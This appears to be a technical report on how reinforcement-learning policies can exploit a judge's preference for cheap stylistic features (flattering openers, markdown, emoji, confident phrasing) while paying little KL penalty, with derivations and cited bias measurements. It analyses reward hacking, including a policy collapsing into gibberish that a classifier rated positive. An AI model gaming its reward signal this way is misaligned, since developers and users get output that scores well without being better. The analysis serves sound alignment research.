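# Judge-Favored Features That Cost Little KL Divergence from the Reference Model

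## Background: training against a judge with a KL penalty

Developers who turn a large language model into an assistant usually finish with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a judge scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge is usually a model too, and its scores only approximate what people want. Many training methods therefore add a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point. The standard measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

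Some of an assistant's habits take up very few words, such as an opening compliment, a markdown header, an emoji, or a confident phrase. If a judge favors one of these, a model might go from using it occasionally to using it nearly every time while the measured divergence stays low. Whether that can happen, and with how little divergence, depends on how the penalty adds up over a response.

### Tokens, policies and judges

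A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model used in some of the early experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software samples a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, if the first three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the probability of that opening is 0.09.

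A model here is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The reference model is a fixed copy, usually of the policy just before reinforcement learning, when supervised fine-tuning has already taught it to imitate good example answers. The two models are identical at the first step of reinforcement learning.

The classic judge is a reward model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained one to score summaries of Reddit posts. Labelers picked the better summary from each pair, and a separate language model that output a single number learned to predict their choices. The policy was then trained to raise that number. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model scored only finished summaries, so the policy got no signal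 about which words had raised the score.

Scores of this kind have no natural zero. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Under the usual statistical model, a response that scores one point higher than the other should win about 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win about 95%.

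A language model can take the place of human labelers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) had a language model choose between responses and trained a reward model on its choices. Human evaluators preferred the resulting policy's summaries to the supervised baseline's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained with human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers also tried replacing the reward model with a language model prompted to rate each response from 1 to 10. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and rescaled the result to get the score. In this report, "judge" means either a reward model or a language model that scores responses directly.

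### The objective

With a penalty in place, training tries to maximize

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy writes, r is the judge's score, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets how much score a unit of divergence costs.

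For a single response, the software subtracts β · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] from the judge's score. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write the response. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the deduction is about 0.3 points. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual implementation, which applies the score at the end of the response and the deduction at each token, in proportion to the change in that token's log probability.

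Values of β are hard to compare across projects because β converts divergence into points of judge score, and the size of a point differs between judges. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical figure for training on problems with checkable answers and treats β = 1 as a stress test. Even with the same β, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that runs with different random seeds sometimes finished at quite different divergences. For some experiments they instead set a target divergence, or KL budget, and let the software adjust β to hold the policy there.

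In theory, the objective also has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. With β at 0.1, if one response scores 0.2 points above another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero. The multiplier depends only on the score, so an extra point has the same effect whether it comes from a better argument or a tidy header.

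Two training methods come up repeatedly in this literature:

- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)**, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely and removes the incentive for any one update to move the policy far from its own previous version. That restraint concerns the last version of the policy, so many small updates can still carry it a long way from the reference model.
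- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)**, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, uses the exact solution above to train the policy straight from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop, and β keeps its role.

### KL divergence, nats and the chain rule

The KL divergence from the policy to the reference model is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in probability.

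Suppose a reference model answers a question with "Yes" 37% of the time and "No" the other 63%. A policy that always answers "Yes" makes that answer 2.7 times as probable, and its KL divergence from the reference model is about one nat. A policy that answers "Yes" 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.62 nats. The "Yes" answers contribute 0.9 × log(0.90/0.37), or 0.80, and the "No" answers, which are rarer than under the reference model, subtract 0.18.

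A single response can thus contribute a negative amount, although the exact average is never below zero, as *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) notes. Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require going through every possible string of text, so developers estimate it from samples and usually report an average over many prompts.

Best-of-n sampling illustrates the scale of KL divergence. It samples n responses from the reference model and keeps the one the judge scores highest, without any training. By a formula that Stiennon and colleagues give, the KL divergence of the chosen responses from the reference model is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 responses and about 10 for the best of 60,000.

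The KL divergence is averaged over the policy's responses rather than the reference model's, so a response the policy has stopped writing adds nothing to the sum. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of reasoning models, concludes that a policy can therefore collapse onto a few "shortcut" patterns without a high penalty, provided the reference model already produced those patterns. The collapse still adds some penalty because the surviving patterns must take up the probability that the others lost. The amount depends on how common the surviving patterns were in the reference model.

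For a response made of many tokens, the divergence breaks up neatly. Probabilities of tokens multiply, so their logarithms add, and the total becomes a sum with one term per position:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σₜ E[ KL at token t, given the text so far ]

By the chain rule, a standard result of information theory, the KL divergence over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, state this for a policy and its reference model, and stress that the expectation is over prefixes written by the policy. If the two models differ only at the first token, the total equals the divergence at that token, however long the response is.

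A KL figure may be the total for a response or that total divided by the number of tokens. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations, which is a third of a nat per token. In an 800-token answer, the same 8 nats would average 0.01 per token. If a policy diverges from the reference model by 1 nat, all of it on the first word of a 500-token answer, the average is 0.002 nats per token, which looks like almost no change.

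### What the penalty is for

The first of the two usual reasons for the KL penalty is that a reward model's scores are most reliable on responses like those in its training comparisons, which are mostly samples from the reference model or something close to it. Rafailov and colleagues describe the constraint as keeping the policy within the region where the reward model is accurate. Lee and colleagues say a reward model becomes "stale" as the policy moves away from the responses it learned from. They offer the prompted judge partly as a remedy, since it was never trained on the reference model's output. A prompted judge can still have blind spots, and training can lead the policy to exploit them.

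The other reason for the penalty is that without it, the policy can stop producing coherent text. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the judge. Without the penalty, the policy continued quite different passages with the same string of words, beginning "! These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% likely to be positive. Adding a bonus for variety did not fix the problem. In this task the penalty helped define the goal, because the classifier scored only tone and the researchers relied on the reference model for coherence and relevance to the passage.

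The penalty is also often credited with preserving diversity. Stiennon and colleagues expected it to stop the policy from settling on a single way of answering. This is compatible with the warning in *ARMOR*, despite the apparent tension, because the KL divergence depends on how much of the answer is fixed. Settling on one exact 40-token summary would usually add a great many nats, because the reference model spreads its probability over so many wordings, while settling on one way to begin would add far fewer.

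*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a last-resort hedge. The penalty limits the damage a faulty score can do by limiting how far the policy can move from the reference model, but it doesn't make the judge's scores any more accurate.

Some recent recipes for reasoning models omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for competition mathematics, drops it, arguing that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. *UloRL* (2025) also omits it. But DAPO also replaces the judge with a rule that gives +1 when the final answer matches the known solution and −1 otherwise, because policies learn to exploit reward models. This rule gives no extra reward for headers or compliments.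 When a model judges open-ended writing, the policy can still learn to exploit that judge, and the KL penalty remains a common way to limit this.

### The argument in three steps

The case against relying on that answer for small stylistic features goes as follows.

1. The judge gives higher scores to responses with a certain feature, whether or not the feature makes them better.
2. The feature rests on a few tokens. Once the policy has written the opening compliment or the mark that begins a header, the rest of the response can continue much as the reference model would have continued it.
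3. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so a change confined to a few of them costs little. The policy can adopt the feature almost everywhere and keep nearly all of the added score.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) remarked in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that very small, well-targeted changes to a policy could substantially alter its behavior while adding little KL divergence. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It divides a model's behavior into long stretches of generated text and the short decisions between them. It then derives that the KL penalty for changing how the model writes a stretch is proportional to the stretch's length, while the penalty for changing a decision does not grow with length. The paper is about how models learn to check their own reasoning, but opening with praise or using a bulleted list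 looks like the same kind of decision.

A KL penalty that does not grow with response length can still be large. If the reference model almost never opens with praise, a policy that always does so makes a very improbable token certain, and the penalty for that one token may exceed any gain in the judge's score. The argument is strongest for features that the reference model already shows fairly often and that the judge clearly prefers.

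## Which features judges reward, and how strongly

Responses with headers often score well, but they also tend to be longer and more thorough, so comparing ordinary responses can't show which of these the judge is rewarding. To separate them, researchers change one feature of a response and leave the rest alone.

### The paired-removal test

In the simplest version of the test, researchers take a response that has the feature, remove only that feature from a copy, and have the judge compare the two. The share of original responses the judge picks over many pairs measures how strongly it favors the feature. A judge with no preference should score near 50%, counting each tie as half a win.

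Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, collected responses to prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. They built 200 pairs of responses for each of seven features: length, bold text, lists, emoji, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They published win rates for all but length. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to act as a judge, preferred the version with bold text in 89.5% of pairs, the one with an affirmative tone in 88.75% and the one with emoji in 86.75%. Its weakest preference was for lists, at 75.75%.

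The six open reward and preference models in the same study agreed much less. FsfairX, a reward model built on Llama 3, preferred the emoji version in only 15% of pairs, while Skywork-Critic, a language model that compares responses, preferred it in 97.25%. The choice of judge could therefore determine whether a policy learns to add or drop emoji. The models came closest to agreeing on bold text, which five of the six favored in at least 77.5% of pairs.

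Very little data can create a preference like this. Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair containing a list from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. That model preferred lists in 51% of test pairs, which is close to indifference. They then added pairs in which the preferred response had a list and the rejected response was a copy without one. The preference rose to 77.5% when these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, and to 71.5% when they made up only 0.14%. The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.7% was about 500 pairs at most. The same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%. A developer who collects human comparisons without checking their formatting could easily introduce an imbalance of that size.

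### What the percentages leave out

A win rate measures how often a judge prefers a feature, not by how much. Suppose two reward models both score bold text higher in 95% of pairs, one by 0.02 points and the other by 0.5. With β at 0.1, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the odds of the bold version by about 1.2 under the first model and about 150 under the second. Zhang and colleagues report only win rates, as do most later studies. A win rate near 90% therefore shows that adopting the feature would usually raise the policy's reward, but not that the gain would exceed the KL penalty.

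Editing a response to remove a feature can also damage it in other ways. Stripping the markers from a list, for example, may leave a string of fragments that nobody would write as prose, and a judge could reasonably prefer the original. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) reduced this problem in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting each response twice. A language model first added the feature, then removed it from the result, and the judge compared the two rewrites. Any damage from rewriting should then affect both versions.

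Another check is to run the edit in both directions. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose behaviors that might explain why a reward model scored one response above another. They then added each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, the behaviors proposed by their most successful explainer raised the score when added in 59% of cases, lowered it when removed in 52%, and did both in 41%. Some of the failures must be wrong guesses, but others may be behaviors that help one response and do nothing for another, which a test that only removes features would miss.

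### Formatting, tone and emoji

Newer prompted judges still favor formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models compare pairs with the same content in markdown and in plain prose. The paper reports the share of pairs that markdown won minus the share that prose won. Converted to win rates, with ties counted as half a win, the results are 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84% for Claude Sonnet 4, 70% for Llama 3.3 and 55% for GPT-4o. Most of these judges favor markdown about as strongly as GPT-4 Turbo favored bold text. Because the pairs change all the markdown at once, the effects of headers, bold text and lists can't be separated. For lists in particular, Bharadwaj and colleagues found a preference of 89.5% across four reward models and three prompted judges.

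Human votes show weaker effects. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind Chatbot Arena, fitted a statistical model that predicted each vote from which two language models were competing and how their answers differed in length and markdown. On a common scale, the coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. For two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in length would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in lists would raise it to less than 51%.

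*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emoji and tone to that analysis. Emoji had almost no effect on votes, with a very slightly negative coefficient. Tone mattered more. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time.

These coefficients are not directly comparable with the paired tests. Arena voters choose between answers from different models, which usually differ in content, and that difference can easily outweigh the effect of a header. In a paired test the content is the same, so even a slight preference can decide every pair. The leaderboard analyses are also observational. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a similar leaderboard, found that users favored responses that were longer, better formatted, or slower to load. Scale suggests that users may associate waiting with more careful thought,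 but some unmeasured difference between the responses could also explain the preference for slower ones.

The effect of openers is harder to isolate. The affirmative tone that Zhang and colleagues tested is the nearest match to an opening like "Sure!", and reward models' preference for it ranged from 21% to 85%. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery with rewrites such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Prompted judges preferred the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for human evaluators, while the reward models favored flattery no more than people did. The rewrites continued the praise past the first sentence, so the result does not show how strongly judges would favor a compliment in the opening words alone.

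### Confident phrasing

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) provides the clearest test of whether judges reward confident phrasing. It added either a confident phrase such as "I am confident that" or a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers to factual questions, without changing the claim itself. The judge saw a reference answer and only had to mark each response correct or incorrect, so the phrasing should have made no difference.

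On one set of correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.7% for plain versions, 91.2% for confident ones and 73.7% for hedged ones. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 95.0% on plain answers to 47.8% on hedged ones, while GPT-4 Turbo's hardly changed. On a sample of 100 items, human evaluators' accuracy was 87.3% for plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

Most of the judges therefore ranked plain answers first, confident answers second and hedged answers last. A policy would gain by dropping its hedges, but would gain little or nothing by adding "certainly". Hedging was enough to reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's answers to those of the weaker GPT-3.5 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers. All five judges are now old, and the larger ones were generally less sensitive, so current judges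 may do better.

### The features compared

Most of these features need only a few characters. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures them by counting exclamation marks, line breaks, and the double asterisks that mark bold text. The token counts in the table are rough estimates, because models split text into tokens differently.

| Feature | Judges' preference | Tokens that carry it | Can it be a real improvement? |
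|---|---|---|---|
| Opener, such as "Sure!" or "Great question!" | Zhang and colleagues, for an affirmative tone: GPT-4 Turbo 88.75%, reward models 21–85% | About 2–5, at the start | Sometimes, as friendliness; it adds no information |
| Headers and bold text | Zhang and colleagues, for bold: GPT-4 Turbo 89.5%, reward models 37.5–99.25%. Soumik, for all markdown: 55–88% | 1–2 per header, 2 per bold phrase | Yes, in long answers that people scan |
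| Lists | Zhang and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo 75.75%, reward models 50–93.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues: 89.5% | 1–2 per item | Yes, for steps or separate options; less so for a connected argument |
| Emoji | Zhang and colleagues: GPT-4 Turbo 86.75%, reward models 15–97.25% | About 1–3 each | Occasionally, in casual chat; Arena votes show no general benefit |
| Confident phrasing | *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*: usually plain first, then confident, then hedged | About 1–6 for a phrase or hedge | Yes, if the confidence is justified |
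| Length | Soumik, for added filler: 44–72% | Every added token, often hundreds | Often, if the extra text adds content |

Twenty bold phrases in an answer would add about 40 tokens of markers, which is more than a single opener takes but still a small part of a long response.

### Why length is a poor example

Length is the best-known bias of reward models, but it is a poor standard example of a feature that adds little KL divergence, because no particular token makes a response long. The policy has to keep going at each point where the reference model might have stopped. If the reference model would stop at a given paragraph break 20% of the time, always continuing past that break adds about 0.22 nats. Continuing past ten such breaks adds about 2.2 nats. A policy can sometimes commit to a long answer early, for instance by introducing a list of ten examples, and the added divergence then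 depends on how often the reference model introduces such lists. In either case, length is a matter of degree, so there is no single base rate from which to calculate the divergence.

Judges also have good reason to reward some long answers. Soumik padded answers with filler to almost three times their length, and separately cut complete answers to about 40% of their length. Llama 3.3 and the two Gemini models favored the padded versions, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter ones. But all five preferred the complete answer to the cut one in at least 88% of pairs. In Scale AI's data, which doesn't separate padding from useful detail, responses 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals won 67% of comparisons, and responses 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

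Length also distorts estimates for other features, since long answers tend to have more formatting. In LMSYS's statistical model, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when length was included.

### Taste or error

Readers often like structure, so a judge that rewards it may be judging correctly. *The RLHF Book* argues that style is closely tied to the information it presents, and that a model people enjoy more has real value. Some of the voting data supports this view. OpenAI's o3 often returned unformatted text on Scale AI's leaderboard, and it rose from ninth place to fifth once the analysis adjusted for markdown. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, attributes 61% of the average Arena user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence. The rest could include gains from qualities such as tone and readability.

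Showing people the same pairs helps separate taste from error. For lists, the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases, so most of that preference looks like ordinary taste. For vague or jargon-heavy answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Soumik found a wider gap on formatting. Across 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges preferred it 73–97% of the time. With only 60 human judgments, the human figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points either way, so the result suggests that those four judges overvalue markdown but doesn't establish by how much.

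People can also prefer a polished wrong answer, so a judge's agreement with human readers doesn't prove quality. A stricter test is whether the judge picks the correct answer when the wrong one has the favored feature. *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, includes pairs in which the wrong answer is better formatted. *SteerRM* (2026) suppressed the internal signals for formatting in six reward models, and their accuracy on those pairs rose by 3.4 to 10.3 points, which shows that formatting had been leading them to choose wrong answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 5.1 points on pairs where the correct answer was better formatted, because the models could no longer use formatting as a shortcut.

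*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a similar test for confidence, in which a language model rewrites wrong answers to sound certain while keeping the mistaken claim. If a judge scores the rewritten answer higher, that is an error regardless of what readers prefer. The results on hedging also count as errors, because the judge was asked only whether the answers were correct.

Broader evidence suggests that judges let style override substance. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that prompted judges put style ahead of factuality and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In July 2026, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) responded to the limits of voting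 with a ranking that combines votes with fact-checks of more than 2 million claims and gives factuality 25% of the weight by default.

A judge can apply a real human preference too widely. In the reward-model training data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people choosing between a structured and an unstructured answer picked the structured one 65.5% of the time. A reward model that learns only this average preference will also favor structure in the remaining third of cases, where people preferred the unstructured answer. It then rewards the policy for using structure on every prompt.

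## The smallest KL cost of making a feature common

The less often the reference model uses a feature, the more KL divergence a policy needs to use it on nearly every prompt. If the reference model opens 10% of its responses with praise and the policy opens 95% of its own that way, the policy's KL divergence is at least about 2 nats, however long the responses are and whatever else changes in them.

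### The two-outcome floor

Let p be the feature's base rate and q the rate at which the policy shows it. Then

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ≥ q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two models that can each give only two answers, "feature" and "no feature".

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. Replacing each response with a less detailed description of it, here a single yes or no, cannot increase the KL divergence between the two models.

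A direct derivation also shows where any extra cost comes from. Under the policy, the probability of a response with the feature is q times that response's share of all the policy's responses with the feature. Under the reference model, it is p times the response's share there. The log ratio is therefore log(q/p) plus the log ratio of the two shares. Responses without the feature work the same way, with 1 − q and 1 − p. Averaging over the policy's responses gives

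KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = floor + q · KL(with) + (1 − q) · KL(without)

where KL(with) compares the two models' responses that have the feature, and KL(without) compares the rest. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with unreliable graders, derives this split for correct and incorrect answers, and the algebra is the same for any yes-or-no property. Neither of the added terms can be negative, so the total cannot fall below the floor. It equals the floor only when the responses with the feature keep their probabilities relative to one another, and so do the responses without it.

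For p = 0.10 and q = 0.95, the first term of the floor is 0.95 × log 9.5, or 2.14. The second is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.90), or −0.14. The total is 1.99 nats.

A toy case with four possible responses shows how a policy's KL divergence can be higher than a feature's frequency requires. The reference model gives probabilities of 6% and 4% to two responses that open with praise, and 54% and 36% to two that don't. A policy that changes these probabilities to 57%, 38%, 3% and 2% keeps the 3:2 ratio within each pair, and its KL divergence is 1.99 nats. A second policy puts the whole 95% on the first response and leaves the last two at 3% and 2%. It opens with praise just as often, but its divergence is 2.48 nats. The extra 0.49 nats comes from concentrating the 95% on one response.

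### The ceiling on that cost

As q approaches 1, the floor approaches log(1/p). Sampling from the reference model until a response has the feature gives exactly this divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calls the resulting policy the filtered model and shows that it has the lowest KL divergence from the reference model of any policy that always satisfies a yes-or-no test. With a base rate of 10%, each response with the feature becomes ten times as likely, so the divergence is log 10, or 2.30 nats.

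This calculation does not depend on the judge's score. A policy can make praise universal with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats from the reference model, whether the judge adds half a point for praise or fifty points. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 points. A larger bonus makes the feature more worthwhile without increasing the penalty.

The table gives the floor for several base rates, in nats.

| Base rate | Policy's rate 50% | Policy's rate 95% | Universal |
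|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.14 | 1.13 | 1.39 |
| 10% | 0.51 | 1.99 | 2.30 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 2.65 | 3.00 |
| 1% | 1.61 | 4.18 | 4.61 |

The floor also limits how common a feature can become at a given total divergence. For example, a policy with a total divergence of 1 nat cannot have raised a feature from 10% of responses to more than about 69%.

Each tenfold drop in the base rate adds 2.30 nats to the KL divergence required to make a feature universal. Because this growth is logarithmic, moderately uncommon features still require little KL divergence, whereas chi-squared divergence, an alternative measure, grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. Very rare features can require much more KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) calculated that writing one highly improbable string in only 1% of responses requires 13.35 nats.

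### A change spread over the whole response

Suppose the judge favors slightly more formal wording throughout a 300-token response, and the policy shifts every word choice to match, adding 0.05 nats of KL divergence per token. That is roughly the divergence from turning an even choice between two words into a 66–34 one. These small shifts add up to 15 nats by the chain rule, more than seven times the divergence from raising the praise opener's frequency from 10% to 95%. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 1.5 points instead of 0.2.

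The opener's short length does not explain its low KL divergence, because the floor does not depend on the number of tokens. The formal rewording requires a large KL divergence because the reference model almost never makes all those small shifts in the same response. Fifteen nats would be enough to make a feature universal even if its base rate were about one in 3 million. If 10% of the reference model's responses were already formal from beginning to end, the policy could adopt that style everywhere with a KL divergence of 2.30 nats, although the style affects every token. A one-token opener with a base rate of one in a million would require 13.8 nats.

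Short features do have an advantage in practice, because a response needs only one or two unusual choices to include them, so the reference model is more likely to produce them by chance. But the smallest KL divergence needed to make a feature common depends on its base rate, not its length directly. A developer can estimate the base rate by counting how often the feature appears in a sample of the reference model's responses.

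### How far the optimal policy goes

The floor gives the price of a feature at any rate q. To find the rate the policy should choose, the price has to be weighed against the judge's bonus. The exact solution of the training objective, introduced earlier, does this weighing. As a formula, it is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) does the rescaling. Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted distribution.

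The proof takes two lines. Putting the definition of π* into the KL divergence from any policy π to π* gives

KL( π ‖ π* ) = KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − E[r]/β + log Z

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The left-hand side is the training objective. On the right, log Z does not depend on the policy, and the last term is smallest only when π equals π*, so the tilted policy is the unique optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula is the same whether the score comes from human preferences or from a correctness check.

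Suppose the judge gives b extra points to any response with the feature and otherwise scores all responses equally. The tilt then multiplies the probability of every response with the feature by the same factor before rescaling, which gives a simple rule for the odds:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) · exp(b/β)

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior and the exponentiated score as evidence. With b at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the judge's bonus is equivalent to evidence favoring the feature with a likelihood ratio of exp(b/β), or about 148 to 1.

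With a base rate of 10%, the odds of opening with praise rise from 1:9 to about 16.5:1, so the optimal policy does so 94% of the time. The average score rises by 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.10), or 0.42 points. The KL divergence is 1.96 nats, so the penalty is about 0.20 points, less than half the gain.

The feature's final rate is very sensitive to the ratio of b to β. With β still at 0.1, a bonus of 0.2 points would raise the rate to 45%, and a bonus of 0.02 points would raise it only to 12%. With the bonus at 0.5, raising β to 1 would hold the rate at 15%, while lowering it to 0.04 would push the rate above 99.9%. *ARMOR* describes β values of 0.1 or below as standard practice. To go from 10% to 95%, a feature needs a bonus of about 5.1 times β.

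The β at which a feature becomes common also depends on its base rate in the reference model. Dymetman calculates that if a correct answer is worth one point, a policy will reach 90% accuracy with β at 0.23 when the reference model is right 10% of the time, and with β at 0.45 when it is right half the time. So at the same β, one feature can become nearly universal while an equally rewarded but initially rarer one does not.

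Real judges also score other things, so the factor exp(b/β) multiplies the odds the optimal policy would have without the bonus, which may differ from the reference model's odds. For example, if responses that open with praise tend to be less accurate and the judge penalizes inaccuracy, the odds without the bonus are lower than the reference model's.

The tilted policy also has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any policy with the same feature rate. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that any policy with the same average bonus, which here means the same feature rate, has a KL divergence from the reference equal to the tilted policy's plus its own divergence from the tilted policy. When the judge rewards only the feature, the tilted policy's KL divergence from the reference equals the two-outcome floor.

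### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure. Suppose the judge scores responses only on whether they open with praise, and breaks ties at random. The chosen response lacks the feature only if all n samples lack it. With a base rate of 10% and n = 16, the probability of that is 0.9^16, or 18.5%, so the feature's rate rises from 10% to 81%. With n = 29, it reaches 95%.

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.84 nats for n = 16. To derive it, rank all the reference model's possible responses by score and let u be each one's percentile, from 0 to 1. For one random sample, every value of u is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density at u is n · u^(n−1), so the log ratio is log n + (n − 1) · log u. The average of log u over the chosen responses is −1/n, which gives the formula.

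The actual divergence for the praise-only judge is smaller, about 1.42 nats. Random tie-breaking leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged, so the divergence equals the two-outcome floor for p = 0.10 and q = 0.81.

The difference comes from ties. The formula measures the divergence between percentiles, but when 10% of responses share the top score, their order within that 10% is arbitrary. Best-of-n still favors the higher percentiles there, although the percentile can't be recovered from the chosen response. Going from percentiles to responses therefore discards information, which by the data-processing inequality cannot increase the divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the bound this way and shows that it is exact when scores vary continuously and never tie.

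*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that the formula, which researchers had commonly treated as exact, is an upper bound. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs and the judge prefers one. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The paper also shows that the formula is close to exact when the reference model is unlikely to write the same response twice among the n samples. That is usually true of long answers, so the formula is reasonable for a judge with finely graded scores.

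One feature can still dominate such a judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives praise a bonus larger than any other difference in score, and ranks the responses with praise, and separately those without it, by a second quality with no ties. Best-of-16 still raises the feature to 81%, but the total KL divergence is now very nearly 1.84 nats. Making the feature more common accounts for 1.42 nats, and selecting for the second quality accounts for the other 0.42.

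### Several features at once

A judge that scores praise highly probably scores other features highly too. The chain rule applies to features as it does to tokens, because we can take any set of choices one at a time. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, splits the divergence between two AI agents into a part for an initial decision and a part for the action that follows.

If features occur independently in both the reference model and the policy, their minimum KL divergences add. Raising three such features from 10% to 95% of responses requires at least 5.98 nats, and putting all three in every response requires at least 6.91 nats, which is ln 1,000 because one reference response in 1,000 has all three.

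The effect on the policy depends on how the developer sets the KL penalty. With a fixed β and additive bonuses, each independent feature's final odds depend only on its own base rate and bonus, so making nine features common does not reduce the incentive to add a tenth. With a fixed KL budget, making one feature common leaves less for the others and for improving the content. Raising four independent features from 10% to 95% would take up nearly all of the 8-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used in one experiment.

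Making two features common requires less KL divergence if they tend to occur together. Suppose headers and bold text each appear in 10% of the reference model's responses, and 8% have both. Putting both in every response requires a KL divergence of at least log(1/0.08), or 2.53 nats, compared with 4.61 if they were independent. Bold text adds only 0.22 nats to the minimum for headers alone.

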